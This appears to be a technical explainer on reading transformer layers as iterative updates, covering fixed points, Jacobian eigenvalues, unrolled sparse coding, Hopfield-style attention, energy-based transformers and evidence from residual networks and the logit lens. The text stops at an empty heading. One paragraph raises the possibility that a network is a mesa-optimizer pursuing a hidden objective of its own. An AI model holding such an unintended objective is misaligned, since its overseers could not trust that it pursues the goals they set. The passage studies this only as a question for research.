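# What unrolled optimization and equilibrium models reveal about transformer layers

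## Layers, iterations and fixed points

A transformer, the type of neural network behind most large language models, passes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) through a stack of layers. It keeps one vector of numbers for each token. Each layer adds a correction to these vectors, and the network makes its prediction from their final values. Iterative algorithms such as gradient descent, the standard method for minimizing a function numerically, similarly start from a rough estimate and add one correction after another.

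Researchers have used the resemblance between layers and iterations in two directions. In unrolled optimization, they start with an algorithm and write a fixed number of its steps as successive layers of a network. In equilibrium models, they start with a layer and take as the output the state to which repeated application of that layer converges. Both approaches turn questions about a transformer partly into questions about whether repeated updates converge, how fast they do so, and how they affect a small disturbance along the way.

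### The transformer block

The network first turns each token into a vector, its embedding. Each layer then takes a linear projection of the current vectors as its input and adds its output to them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls these vectors the residual stream. At any depth, the stream is the sum of the original embedding and all the layer outputs so far. Information added by one layer stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

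A block consists of two sublayers. The attention sublayer moves information between tokens: for each token it computes a weighted average over vectors derived from that token and the earlier ones, with weights that depend on the vectors themselves. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) sublayer then transforms each token's vector separately. In the most common design, each sublayer begins by normalizing its input, which means rescaling each vector to a standard size. Write h for the whole residual stream, a for attention together with its normalization, and m for the MLP together with its own. The block computes

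u = h + a(h)

h_next = u + m(u)

and substituting the upper line into the lower one gives

h_next = h + g(h), where g(h) = a(h) + m(h + a(h)).

The equation by itself has little content, since any function f takes this form if we set g(h) = f(h) − h. The transformer is particular in that it carries h past the sublayers unchanged, so a block leaves the state as it was when its sublayers add zero.

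Some designs depart from this. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) describes a general block with four optional normalizations, two of which come after an addition and rescale the sum. *Multi-Head Attention Residuals* (2026) describes a larger change, in which each sublayer receives a learned weighted mixture of the token embedding and all earlier sublayer outputs. The next state then depends on the whole history, so analyzing the computation as an iteration requires including that history in the state.

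### Interpretation, architecture, definition

Three statements about layers and iterations sound alike but need different evidence.

We can interpret a stack of different layers as an algorithm in which the layers' corrections work towards a common result, even though each layer has its own weights. Only measurements on trained networks can support or refute this interpretation. Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks Learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, proposed that groups of layers in residual networks, an earlier architecture with the same additive form as transformers, refine one estimate instead of computing a new representation at each layer. A stack of different layers also has no natural limit. A transformer with 32 layers has no thirty-third, so we must choose which layer to repeat before we can find where the process would end.

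A looped transformer applies the same block repeatedly, with identical parameters at every step (weight tying), which one can check in the code. Its update is h_next = f(h; x), where h is the current state and x is the encoded input. Many designs supply x again at every iteration (input injection). Weight tying does not force the state to settle, and a designer may stop the loop after eight iterations whether or not it has.

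A deep equilibrium model (DEQ) defines its output as a fixed point, a state z that satisfies z = f(z; x) (Bai, Kolter and Koltun, 2019, *Deep Equilibrium Models*). A numerical solver can find z by applying f repeatedly or by a faster method, and the output is the same as long as the solver finds the same solution.

Neither tied weights nor convergence to a fixed point proves that a network gradually refines an answer. Bai and colleagues point out that a weight-tied network can represent any deep network of equal depth if its width grows linearly with that depth. *Reversible Deep Equilibrium Models* (McCallum, Arora and Foster, 2025) explains that the wide state holds the hidden states of all L original layers side by side, each in its own slot. Every application of the wide block computes all L layers at once, with layer 1 acting on the input x, layer 2 on the contents of slot 1, layer 3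 on the contents of slot 2, and so on. Slot 1 is correct after one application, slot 2 after two, and after L applications the whole state is correct and stops changing. This network has tied weights and reaches a fixed point exactly, even though the original layers may have had nothing in common.

### A quadratic with two curvatures

A small example makes the vocabulary concrete. Take the function

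L(w) = ½(w₁² + 10w₂²) − x₁w₁ − x₂w₂

of two variables w₁ and w₂, where x = (x₁, x₂) is the input. Its curvature is 1 along w₁, the shallow direction, and 10 along w₂, the steep direction. Gradient descent with step size α moves against the slope:

w₁ → w₁ + α(x₁ − w₁)

w₂ → w₂ + α(x₂ − 10w₂)

As in a transformer block, each step adds a correction to the state and uses the input. Let x = (1, 10) and start from w = (0, 0).

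A fixed point of an update f is a state p that the update leaves unchanged, so f(p; x) = p. For an update of the form h + g(h), the correction is zero at a fixed point, so g(p) = 0. In the example, the fixed point is (1, 1), the minimum of L, and a different input would move it. Some functions have no fixed point (adding 1 to a number always changes it), and others have many.

The step size α does not change where the fixed point is, but it does affect whether the iteration converges to it. Each step multiplies the error in the shallow direction by 1 − α and the error in the steep direction by 1 − 10α. *Why Momentum Really Works*, an online article about optimization, derives the general multiplier, which is 1 − αλ for a direction of curvature λ. The errors all shrink only if every multiplier lies strictly between −1 and 1, which here requires 0 < α < 0.2.

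| Step size α | Shallow multiplier | Steep multiplier | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.85 | −0.5 | Slow, steady approach in one direction; alternating approach in the other |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | −1 | The steep error changes sign for ever and never shrinks |
| 0.21 | 0.79 | −1.1 | The steep error alternates and grows |

At α = 0.15, the steep variable w₂ takes the values 0, 1.5, 0.75, 1.125 and 0.9375, overshooting the target by less each time. After ten steps its error is about 0.1% of the original, while the shallow error is still 20%. At α = 0.21, the shallow error falls faster, but ten steps multiply the steep error by 2.6. The point (1, 1) is still a fixed point, but any run that starts with even a slight error in w₂ moves away from it.

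For a nonlinear update, the multipliers come from the Jacobian J, the matrix of the update's derivatives. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which coordinate i of the new state changes with coordinate j of the old state. A small disturbance δ becomes approximately Jδ after one step. If J only scales or flips a nonzero vector v, so that Jv = λv, then λ is an eigenvalue of J. The multipliers in the table are the eigenvalues of the example's Jacobian.

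The spectral radius ρ(J) is the largest modulus among the eigenvalues (for a real number, its absolute value). It is 0.85 at α = 0.15 and 1.1 at α = 0.21. If ρ(J) is below 1 at a fixed point, every sufficiently small disturbance eventually dies out, and the fixed point is an attractor. If it is above 1, some disturbances grow. If it is exactly 1, ρ(J) alone does not determine whether disturbances grow. TU Delft's *Discrete Dynamical Systems*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). Its eigenvalues are both 1, yet some disturbances grow without limit, by the same amount at every step.

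The operator norm ‖J‖ is the largest factor by which J can lengthen any vector in a single step. An update is a contraction if there is a number k below 1 such that

‖f(u; x) − f(v; x)‖ ≤ k‖u − v‖

for all states u and v. One step then brings any two states closer together. A contraction has exactly one fixed point for each input, and after n steps the distance to it is at most kⁿ times what it was. The example at α = 0.15 is a contraction with k = 0.85. Convergence of this kind is cheap to obtain and can be worthless: Labovich (2026), in *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers*, notes that a contraction without access to the input gives the same output whatever the input was.

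Programs often test for convergence by checking whether the fixed-point error, ‖f(z; x) − z‖, has fallen below some tolerance. When convergence is slow, this error can be small even though z is still far from the fixed point. With a multiplier of 0.85, one step covers 15% of the remaining distance, so that distance is about seven times the fixed-point error. With a multiplier of 0.99, the distance is a hundred times the error.

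### Complex eigenvalues and spirals

Plain gradient descent can approach its target steadily or by alternating from side to side, but it cannot circle the target. Its Jacobian, the identity matrix minus α times the matrix of second derivatives, is symmetric, so its eigenvalues are real. Other updates can have complex eigenvalues, which come in pairs a ± bi when the Jacobian is real. For each pair, there is a plane in which the update rotates the state and scales it by the modulus √(a² + b²). The state spirals into the fixed point if the modulus is below 1 and away from it if the modulus is above 1.

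Momentum produces such pairs. It adds a velocity y for each direction, so the state has two numbers per direction. Each step sets y to β times its old value plus the current slope, then moves the variable by −αy. With α = 0.15 and β = 0.5, all the eigenvalues in the example are complex with modulus √0.5, about 0.71. The error therefore eventually shrinks faster than under plain gradient descent, where the factor is 0.85. If the velocity starts at zero, the error in the steep direction runs −1, 0.5, 0.5, −0.25, −0.25, 0.125, and the state makes a quarter-turn per step in the plane of velocity and error. In the shallow direction it turns only about 17 degrees per step.

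The difference gives a partial test of what a network computes. If the Jacobian of a repeated block has complex eigenvalues at its fixed point, the block is not performing plain gradient descent on any smooth function of its state, though it might be performing a variant with momentum.

Damping can stabilize some unstable updates. A damped update moves only a fraction η of the way from h to f(h; x). This leaves the fixed points unchanged, and *Fixed-Point Reasoners* (2026) shows that each eigenvalue λ becomes 1 + η(λ − 1). With η = 0.5, the divergent multiplier −1.1 from the table becomes −0.05, but the shallow multiplier rises from 0.79 to about 0.9, so the slow direction converges even more slowly. A small enough η stabilizes any fixed point whose eigenvalues, including complex pairs, all have real part below 1, but no positive η stabilizes a fixed point with an eigenvalue whose real part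 is 1 or more.

### Growth before decay

In all the plain gradient-descent cases the spectral radius and the operator norm coincide. They need not. Let M be the matrix with rows (0.5, 4) and (0, 0.5). Both its eigenvalues are 0.5, so repeated multiplication by M shrinks every vector to zero in the end. Its operator norm is about 4.06. The disturbance (0, 1) develops as follows:

(0, 1) → (4, 0.5) → (4, 0.25) → (3, 0.125) → (2, 0.06) → (1.25, 0.03) → (0.75, 0.02)

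The disturbance quadruples in the first step and falls below its original length only at the sixth. This happens because the second coordinate is multiplied by 4 and added to the first, and the halving at each step takes several steps to offset that increase. If a network stopped after three iterations, the disturbance would be three times its original length, even though the spectral radius is 0.5.

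Whether M is a contraction depends on how we measure length. If we weight the second coordinate sixteen times as much as the first, multiplying any vector by M shortens it to at most 0.64 of its length. An operator norm above 1 therefore does not rule out convergence, and large temporary errors can still occur when the spectral radius is below 1. Momentum can also produce such errors. *Non-normal spectral signatures of instability in neural network training dynamics* (2026) calculates, for one setting with a spectral radius below 1, a fivefold amplification in the first step and amplification above 1 for about thirty steps.

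Looped transformers show this gap between norm and radius. In *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers*, Buehlmaier (2026) measured both in small models with random weights, using 16 tokens of 32 numbers each. Each iteration keeps a fixed fraction of the old state and adds the block's output. With a fraction of 0.3, the operator norm at the fixed point averaged 1.88 and the spectral radius 0.84; with a fraction of 0.9, they averaged 1.07 and 0.97. Every model that converged had a spectral radius below 1 and an operator norm above 1.

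Attention is one reason for the gap. In a language model, later tokens depend on earlier ones but not the reverse, just as the first coordinate in M depends on the second. Buehlmaier proves that the eigenvalues of the whole Jacobian are then those of the separate tokens. The influence of one token on another, like the 4 in M, affects temporary growth but does not change the eigenvalues at a given state. In the measured models, this influence was only about a fifth of the block's operator norm, so much of the gap probably arises within single tokens.

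For an ordinary transformer, whose layers differ, the eigenvalues of each layer's Jacobian are an even weaker guide to how a disturbance grows, because growth depends on the product of the Jacobians. Suppose M alternates with its transpose, the matrix with rows (0.5, 0) and (4, 0.5). Both have spectral radius 0.5, yet each pair of steps can multiply a disturbance by about 16.5, so it can grow without bound. *Non-Normal Route to Chaos* (2026) studies sustained growth from such products in systems where every step looks stable by its eigenvalues.

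A Jacobian also describes an update only near a given state. If a saturating function limits the steep update in the divergent example, an error e might become −1.1 tanh(e) instead of −1.1e. The two are almost equal near zero, so the fixed point still repels nearby states. But tanh never exceeds 1 in size, and the error ends up alternating between about 0.55 and −0.55, a cycle that is also an attractor. Normalization limits the output of a transformer's sublayers in a comparable way. One or two of every ten of Buehlmaier's random models, depending on the fraction, stayed within bounds for 20,000 iterations without settling.

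Such behaviour could affect reliability. A looped model whose state keeps moving may give an answer that depends on when the loop stops, and a model that settles may settle on a wrong answer. The behaviour could also indicate a hidden objective. The updates in the quadratic example minimize an explicit function L, and a trained network whose layers did the same might be a mesa-optimizer, a model that runs an optimization process with an objective of its own. Convergence alone would be poor evidence of this. Repeated multiplication by M also converges from every starting point, but its corrections are not gradient steps on any function because M is not symmetric. Which of these behaviours do transformers show, and do they make the models less reliable or reveal an unintended objective?

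## Deriving a layer as one step of an optimization algorithm

Unrolling began as a way to speed up a slow algorithm. In sparse coding, a program approximates an input x, such as a small patch of an image, by adding together a few patterns from a fixed dictionary. The columns of a matrix D hold the patterns, and a vector z, the code, holds one coefficient for each pattern. The best code minimizes

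E(z) = ½‖x − Dz‖² + μ‖z‖₁

Here ½‖x − Dz‖² measures the reconstruction error, and ‖z‖₁, the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, penalizes codes that use many patterns. ISTA, the iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm, repeats two operations. It takes a gradient step of size 1/L on the reconstruction error, where L must exceed the largest eigenvalue of DᵀD. It then moves every coefficient towards zero by θ = μ/L, stopping at zero. Collecting terms gives

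z_next = shrink(Wx + Sz), where W = Dᵀ/L and S = I − DᵀD/L.

This update has the form of a neural-network layer with tied weights and input injection. Gregor and LeCun (2010), in *Learning Fast Approximations of Sparse Coding*, kept this form but stopped the loop after a fixed number of steps. They trained W, S and θ to bring the final z as close as possible to the optimal code, which they had computed with a slower method. On 10 × 10 patches of natural images with a dictionary of 100 patterns, one step of this learned ISTA was as accurate as 18 steps of FISTA, a version of ISTA with momentum. With 400 patterns, one step was as accurate as 35 steps of FISTA.

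The learned network is faster because it only has to work on inputs like those in its training data. A one-dimensional example shows the drawback. Let D = 1, μ = 1 and L = 2, so that W, S and θ are all ½. For x = 3 the best code is 2. Starting from shrink(Wx) = 1, ISTA produces 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on. If we instead train S alone to give the best answer after one step, we get S = 1, which takes the code from 1 to 2 and is also exact for every other input. But if we keep running this network, it produces 3, 4, 5 and so on, growing without limit. Gregor and LeCun point out that a learned network is not guaranteed to converge to the optimal code when it runs for more steps than it did in training.

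Learning can also remove the symmetry of S. Gregor and LeCun built S from two smaller matrices to reduce computation, and they got worse results when they forced the two matrices to be equal, which makes S symmetric.

### Attention as a step on the Hopfield energy

Attention compares a query vector, computed from one token, with a key vector for each token that token can attend to. The softmax function turns the resulting scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and attention uses these weights to average the value vectors. Queries, keys and values are all linear projections of the residual stream.

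Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues obtained this operation from a Hopfield network, a model of memory that stores patterns at low points of an energy function and retrieves one by moving downhill from a partial cue. In *Hopfield Networks is All You Need* (2020), the stored patterns x₁, …, x_N are the columns of a matrix X, and a state ξ has the energy

E(ξ) = −(1/β) log Σᵢ exp(β xᵢ·ξ) + ½‖ξ‖² + constant.

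The logarithm is approximately the largest of the inner products xᵢ·ξ, so the energy is low when ξ points towards a stored pattern, and the quadratic term keeps ξ from growing without limit. The constant β (unrelated to the β of momentum) sets how sharply the energy favours the best match. With p = softmax(βXᵀξ), the gradient is ξ − Xp. *Entropy Rectifying Guidance for Diffusion and Flow Models* (2025) writes out a gradient step of size γ:

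ξ_next = ξ + γ(Xp − ξ)

At γ = 1 the old state cancels and ξ_next = Xp, a weighted average of the stored patterns.

This step never raises the energy, although a step this long could overshoot on some other functions. The negated logarithmic term is concave, so it lies on or below its tangent plane at the current state ξ. Replacing the term with that plane gives a quadratic that equals E at ξ and is never below E. The quadratic has its minimum at Xp, so moving there lowers the quadratic, and E falls too because it lies on or below the quadratic.

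With two stored numbers, 1 and −1, the update becomes ξ_next = tanh(βξ). Starting from 0.3 with β = 2, the state moves to 0.54, 0.79 and 0.92, then settles near 0.96. With β = 10, it reaches 0.995 in one step. With β at 1 or below, the state converges to 0, the average of the two patterns, from any starting point. In the general case, Ramsauer and colleagues find fixed points near a single pattern, near the average of a group of similar patterns, or near the average of all the patterns. They also prove that one update comes very close to the fixed point when the patterns are well separated, which matters because a transformer layer applies its attention only once.

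To recover the transformer's formula, let the stored patterns be the keys K and the states be the queries Q, and set β = 1/√d, where d is the length of a key. Multiplying the update by a matrix W_V then gives softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V with V = KW_V. (In a transformer, a separate matrix computes the values directly from the tokens.)

This equivalence covers only part of what a transformer does. The energy is defined for one query with fixed keys, but a transformer writes the output back into the residual stream, from which the next layer computes new keys and queries. The value matrix acts after the step that lowers the energy, and its output may not have a lower energy than the query. The residual connection also adds Xp to the state instead of replacing the state with it, which is a gradient step on the logarithmic term alone. That term has no minimum, because lengthening ξ in the direction of a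 stored pattern always lowers it, so normalization or another layer would have to keep the state bounded.

### Accounting for the whole block

A block also contains an MLP, and in self-attention all the tokens move at once. Yang, Huang and Wipf (2022), in *Transformers from an Optimization Perspective*, looked for a single energy that would cover both. For token vectors y₁, …, y_n, their attention term is

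E₁ = −Σᵢⱼ exp(−½‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²) + ½Σᵢ‖yᵢ‖²

which is low when the tokens are close to one another and to the origin. An argument like the one with the tangent plane yields an update that replaces each token by a weighted average of all the tokens. If the tokens have equal length, which normalization can enforce, the weights are those of softmax attention. Trainable weights enter through a change of coordinates, and this forces queries and keys to share one matrix. The score between two tokens is then the same in both directions, whereas an ordinary transformer has separate matrices and can give the two directions different scores.

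For the MLP, Yang and colleagues use a linear map followed by ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. If the linear map's matrix is symmetric, the map is a gradient step on a quadratic energy E₂. ReLU then projects the result onto the vectors with no negative entries.

Alternating between the two energies can also raise their sum. Let the attention energy be f(y) = ½y² and the MLP energy be g(y) = ½(y − 2)². Their sum is lowest at y = 1. Starting there, a step of size 0.5 on f moves y to 0.5, and an equal step on g moves it to 1.25, where the sum is higher than at the start. With repeated steps, y converges to 4/3 at the end of each block and 2/3 in the middle. With steps of 0.1, the value at the end of each block converges to about 1.05. Yang and colleagues prove a general version of this: with small enough steps, the combined energy falls while the state is outside some region around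 the optimum, but may fluctuate inside it. The weights must also be the same in every layer, since otherwise each layer has a different energy. *A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers* (2026) accordingly describes their model as a symmetric transformer with shared weights.

Hoover, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Energy Transformer*, worked in the opposite direction. They chose an energy and accepted whatever architecture followed from it. For a single attention head, their attention energy is

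−(1/β) Σ_C log Σ_{B≠C} exp(β k_B·q_C)

where k_B is the key of token B and q_C the query of token C. Because keys and queries both depend on the moving tokens, the gradient for each token has two parts. One is ordinary attention, except that the query matrix determines the values. The other has no counterpart in a standard transformer: it moves a token towards the queries of those tokens that give it a large attention weight. Without this extra part, repeated application need not lower the energy.

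The MLP in this design must use the transpose of its input weights as its output weights. It runs in parallel with attention, so the block follows the gradient of their summed energy and avoids the problem of alternating between the two. Hoover and colleagues prove that the energy falls in continuous time, but a program takes finite steps, which must be small enough for the energy to keep falling. They trained one such block to fill in photographs with half the patches masked, applying it 12 times to each image.

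CRATE, the architecture of *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction* (2023), starts from a goal for the token vectors Z. They should lie close to a few low-dimensional subspaces and have few nonzero entries. The quantity to minimize is

Rᶜ(Z; U) + λ‖Z‖₀ − R(Z)

R(Z) estimates how many bits it takes to encode all the tokens together at a given precision. Its formula is ½ log det(I + cZZᵀ), where c is a constant. Rᶜ(Z; U) estimates how many bits it takes to encode them with a separate code for each of several learned subspaces U, and ‖Z‖₀ counts the nonzero entries of Z. A low value of the objective means that the tokens are compact within each subspace but spread out overall. The attention sublayer takes a step that lowers Rᶜ, and an ISTA step, the same operation that Gregor and LeCun unrolled, replaces the MLP. *Scaling White-Box Transformers for Vision* (2024) points out that this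 derivation requires each attention head to use the same matrix for queries, keys and values.

| Derivation | Attention | MLP | When the energy falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramsauer and colleagues | Fixed keys; values are a linear function of keys | Not covered | At every update, before the value matrix acts |
| Yang and colleagues | One matrix for queries and keys | Symmetric linear map, then ReLU | With small steps, away from the optimum |
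| Hoover and colleagues | Extra term; the query matrix determines the values | Output weights are the transpose of the input weights | In continuous time |
| CRATE | One matrix per head for queries, keys and values | ISTA step | Each layer has its own objective |

*White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction* criticizes energies reverse-engineered from existing architectures as complex and hard to interpret. The criticism is partly fair, because knowing that E₁ decreases reveals little about what a network has computed. CRATE's objective is clearer, but it describes an architecture whose attention and MLP both differ from those of commonly used transformers.

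### The symmetry test

The restrictions in the table largely follow from a fact of calculus. Suppose a sublayer adds g(h) to the state h, where g is smooth and h can be any vector. Then g is the negative gradient of some scalar function E exactly when the Jacobian of g is symmetric at every state.

If g = −∇E, the entry in row i and column j of its Jacobian is −∂²E/∂hᵢ∂hⱼ, so the Jacobian is symmetric because the order of differentiation doesn't matter. Conversely, if the Jacobian is symmetric, the integral of g along a path depends only on the path's endpoints, so minus that integral from a fixed starting point defines E. The update g(h) = (−h₂, h₁) has no such E. Its Jacobian, with rows (0, −1) and (1, 0), is not symmetric, and g points counterclockwise everywhere on a circle around the origin. E would have to decrease all the way around the circle and still return to its starting value,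 which is impossible.

The classical Hopfield network is an early case of the same condition. Dai and Du (2026) note in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* that it has a global energy if its connections are symmetric. For an MLP with input weights A, activation function r and output weights B, the Jacobian is B diag(r′) A, which is symmetric when B = Aᵀ, as in the Energy Transformer, but generally not when A and B are unrelated. For attention with fixed keys, the Hopfield update has the symmetric Jacobian βX(diag(p) − ppᵀ)Xᵀ, but an independent value matrix breaks the symmetry.

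For self-attention to be a plain gradient step on one scalar function of all the tokens, the influence of token i on token j must also mirror the influence of j on i. Most language models violate this condition by design, because information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. Their attention therefore cannot be such a step unless it moves no information between tokens. A weaker interpretation is still possible, in which each token has its own energy and the earlier tokens stay fixed. *Revisiting Transformer Layer Parameterization Through Causal Energy Minimization* (2026) treats each sublayer as a single gradient step on an energy, without requiring convergence.

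As in the quadratic example, symmetry keeps the eigenvalues real, so repeated gradient steps on one function may overshoot but cannot spiral. Alternating steps on two different functions can spiral even without momentum, because a gradient step that overshoots in one direction acts like a reflection, and two reflections make a rotation. For example, suppose one function has curvature 0.1 along the first axis and 1.9 along the second, and another has the same curvatures along the two diagonals. Steps of size 1 converge on either function alone, while alternating between them rotates the state by 90 degrees per block and multiplies its length by 0.81. Complex eigenvalues in a whole block therefore do not rule out that its attention and its MLP are each gradient steps. If at least one of the two steps is too short to overshoot in any direction, the eigenvalues of the pair stay real.

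A scalar can also fall at every step when the update is not plain gradient descent. Multiplying by the asymmetric matrix M from the previous section always reduces a suitably weighted length. The Energy Transformer computes the gradient with respect to normalized tokens but applies it to the tokens before normalization, so its Jacobian is not generally symmetric. Its energy still falls, and the Jacobian's eigenvalues are still real.

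### Clusters and cycles

If attention moves every token towards a weighted average of the others, repeating it should eventually make the tokens alike. Mathematicians have studied this in an idealized transformer that has only attention, the same weights in every layer, and so many layers that depth can be treated as continuous time. Normalization keeps each token on a sphere. The tokens' motion depends on the value matrix V and on a matrix A, which combines the query and key matrices and determines the attention scores.

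Li, Maranzatto and colleagues (2026) review the earlier results in *On the Diverse Dynamical Behaviors Arising in Deep Linear Transformers*. If A is symmetric and V is a multiple of A, the tokens follow the gradient of an energy. If both are the identity matrix, all the tokens converge to a single point. Researchers call this over-smoothing, or rank collapse, because a matrix whose rows are all equal has rank 1. It would make a deep network useless for any task that needs different outputs for different tokens. Yang and colleagues guard against it by replacing ‖yᵢ‖² in their energy with ‖yᵢ − xᵢ‖², where xᵢ is the token's original input. The new term pulls each token back towards that input, which is a form of input injection.

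Li and colleagues prove that other weight matrices produce motion that never settles. They study linear attention, in which the attention weights are plain inner products instead of exponentials, with two-dimensional tokens that move on a circle. If A is the identity and V has rows (a, b) and (−b, a), with a positive and b nonzero, the tokens gather at two opposite points that keep rotating around the circle. If V instead has rows (a, b) and (−b, −a), with a and b both positive, the tokens gather at two fixed opposite points when a is at least as large as b. When a is smaller than b, the overall arrangement moves periodically for almost every starting position, and no clusters form. The eigenvalues of V, ±√(a² − b²), are real when a is at least as large as b and imaginary when it is smaller.

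No gradient flow could behave this way, because its energy would have to decrease all the way around a closed loop yet return to its starting value. Neither choice of V is a multiple of A, so the result agrees with the earlier condition.

The proofs of these cycles assume infinitely many tokens and a special family of starting arrangements. Li and colleagues also simulated 200 tokens in 100 dimensions, with V built from the same two-by-two blocks, and saw rotation and periodic motion under both linear and exponential attention. With V equal to the identity and one class of A, however, tokens under linear attention failed to cluster, while tokens under exponential attention all gathered at one point. The theorems show what attention can do with suitable weights, but not how often training finds such weights. Li and colleagues see a qualitative resemblance to the cycles that Blayney and colleagues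 measured in looped language models, but their own model has no MLP and no finite steps, so the mechanism may differ.

### From a possible step to a trained layer

A derivation proves that some choice of weights makes a layer an optimization step. Whether a trained layer is one depends on the weights that training found, and the claim is meaningful only if we specify the energy, or at least a restricted class of energies, in advance. For any finite set of distinct states, there is a smooth function whose negative gradient at each state equals the layer's update. Recording a layer's output on a million inputs therefore could never refute the claim that it descends some function. Measuring how the update changes when the state changes slightly could refute it, because the symmetry test applies to those derivatives.

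Yang and colleagues tested a specific energy. They built 12-layer transformers with symmetric weights for two collections of film reviews, IMDB and SST2, and averaged the energy over 200 test examples. The average fell from layer to layer, both with random weights and after 2,000 training steps. Since it fell even with random weights, the decrease seems to come from the architecture rather than from what the networks learned. The average can also fall even if the energy rises on some examples.

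Measurements on CRATE are more revealing because its designers derived the layers from a stated objective. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) reports that every layer lowers both the compression measure Rᶜ and the sparsity measure. *An In-depth Investigation of Sparse Rate Reduction in Transformer-like Models* (2024) evaluated the complete objective, including the −R(Z) term, on networks that classify small images. With random weights, the objective fell almost steadily over the first nine layers and then rose. The objective's value gradually increased during training.

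The two findings are compatible. Squeezing the tokens together lowers Rᶜ, which improves the objective, but it can also lower R(Z), which worsens it. *An In-depth Investigation of Sparse Rate Reduction in Transformer-like Models* suggests that the untrained layers compress too much and discard useful information, and that training counteracts this to improve the representations for the task. If so, training moved the network away from the objective its layers were built to minimize, because it was minimizing a different loss at the output. An ordinary transformer is even less constrained to minimize such an objective, since its design doesn't tie its weights to an energy.

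## Whether trained networks refine one estimate layer by layer

A network could improve an estimate from layer to layer without minimizing any energy that its designers chose. Greff and colleagues proposed that residual networks (ResNets) do this. In the image classifiers they examined, each block consists of a few convolution layers, and the blocks form stages. The state keeps the same dimensions within a stage, and a projection changes them between stages. Greff and colleagues argue that the features become more abstract only between stages, and that within a stage, the first block makes a rough estimate of the features and the remaining blocks improve it.

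### Features that keep their identity

For the blocks in a stage to refine one estimate, each coordinate of the state must stand for the same feature throughout the stage. Write aₖ for the value of a feature after block k, and A for the value it is approaching. Greff and colleagues require that the average of aₖ − A over all inputs be zero. An early estimate may be far off for a particular image, but it is not too high or too low on average. The correction each block adds must therefore also average zero.

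They tested this on a 50-layer ResNet with 5,000 images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In the first three stages the error averaged close to zero, and its standard deviation shrank from block to block. In the fourth stage, which has three blocks, the estimates were too low on average.

This test is weak because a random walk would pass it. The natural choice for A is the output of the stage's last block, which makes the error zero at that block whatever the blocks compute. If four blocks each added an independent random correction with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the errors after successive blocks would have standard deviations of 1.73, 1.41, 1 and 0.

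Experiments that damage a network are more informative. Greff and colleagues cite work by Veit, Wilber and Belongie, who removed single layers from trained networks. In a 15-layer network without residual connections, removing any layer raised the error on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, to about 90%, no better than guessing. In ResNets, removing a layer usually raised the error only slightly, though more for early layers and those that change the dimensions. When Veit and colleagues shuffled layers within the stages of a 110-layer ResNet, the error rose smoothly with the amount of shuffling. They explained these results by treating a ResNet as an average over many shallow networks. Robustness to damage alone is not enough to choose between that explanation and refinement of one estimate.

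### Corrections that lower the loss

Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, gave the idea a more precise form. Let a block add F(h) to the state h, and let L(h) be the loss if the classifier read h directly. For a small correction,

L(h + F(h)) ≈ L(h) + F(h)·∇L(h).

Training lowers the final loss, so it favours corrections whose inner product with the gradient ∇L is negative. Jastrzębski and colleagues measured the cosine between the correction and the gradient in four kinds of ResNet. It was negative on average in every block, and more negative in later blocks.

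In the last block of a 110-layer ResNet, the cosine between the block's correction and the loss gradient was about −0.1. The state there has 4,096 coordinates, and a random direction would typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in magnitude, so the alignment is real. It is also slight, since the correction points about 84 degrees away from steepest descent and only about 1% of its squared length lies along the gradient. Any small correction that lowers the loss has a negative inner product with the gradient, so the negative sign follows from successful training and does not show that the block computes a gradient step. The true gradient also depends on the correct label, which the network never receives as input.

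In the same experiments, early blocks behaved differently from late ones. In a ResNet with ten blocks of equal size, the first few changed the state most, by up to twice its length, and removing the first block ruined the predictions. Most later blocks made small changes, and the network did almost as well after removing any single one. Jastrzębski and colleagues conclude that early blocks learn new representations and later blocks refine them. The contrast was weaker in the 110-layer ResNet, where projections between the stages also change the representation.

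If the last block performs a step of an iterative method, running it again should do no harm. Jastrzębski and colleagues ran the last block of the 110-layer ResNet 20 extra times, and the activations exploded. They then scaled the block's output to keep the state near its usual values. The cosine then stayed negative at every extra step, and the training loss fell from 0.0012 to 0.0010, but the test loss rose. About 51 test images were borderline, meaning that a change of less than 10% in probability would alter whether the prediction was correct. Accuracy on these images rose from 43% to 53%, a gain of about five images.

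Later blocks can share weights if the network is trained that way. In one version of the 110-layer ResNet, the blocks from the fifth onwards within each stage shared one set of weights. Sharing alone again made the activations explode, but giving each of these blocks its own normalization largely solved the problem. The shared network then had a third of the original's parameters and a test error of 6.62% on CIFAR-10, compared with 6.13% for the original.

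### Reading a prediction before the last layer

In an ordinary language model the residual stream has the same width at every layer, so there are no projections to mark where one stage ends. Researchers instead look at how the model's prediction develops. After the last layer, the model normalizes the state h of a token, multiplies it by an output matrix W and applies softmax, which gives a probability for every possible next token. The logit lens, which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, does the same with the state after an earlier layer:

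p = softmax(W norm(h))

The result is the prediction the model would make if the remaining layers added nothing.

Early layers may store information in directions that W does not read, and the logit lens then gives a poor prediction. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) introduces the tuned lens, which corrects for this by replacing h with Ah + b before the readout. Researchers train a separate A and b for each layer to bring the readout close to the model's final prediction, while keeping the model's weights fixed. However, a trained map may extract information that the model itself has not yet turned into a prediction.

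The logit lens readout always matches the final prediction at the last layer, so that match is not evidence of refinement. The layers at which the readout changes are more informative. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) applied the logit lens to Llama 3.1 70B, an 80-layer model, on school mathematics problems. The readout began to approach the final prediction only around the middle of the network, after which its five most likely tokens increasingly matched the model's final five.

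### Skipping and swapping layers

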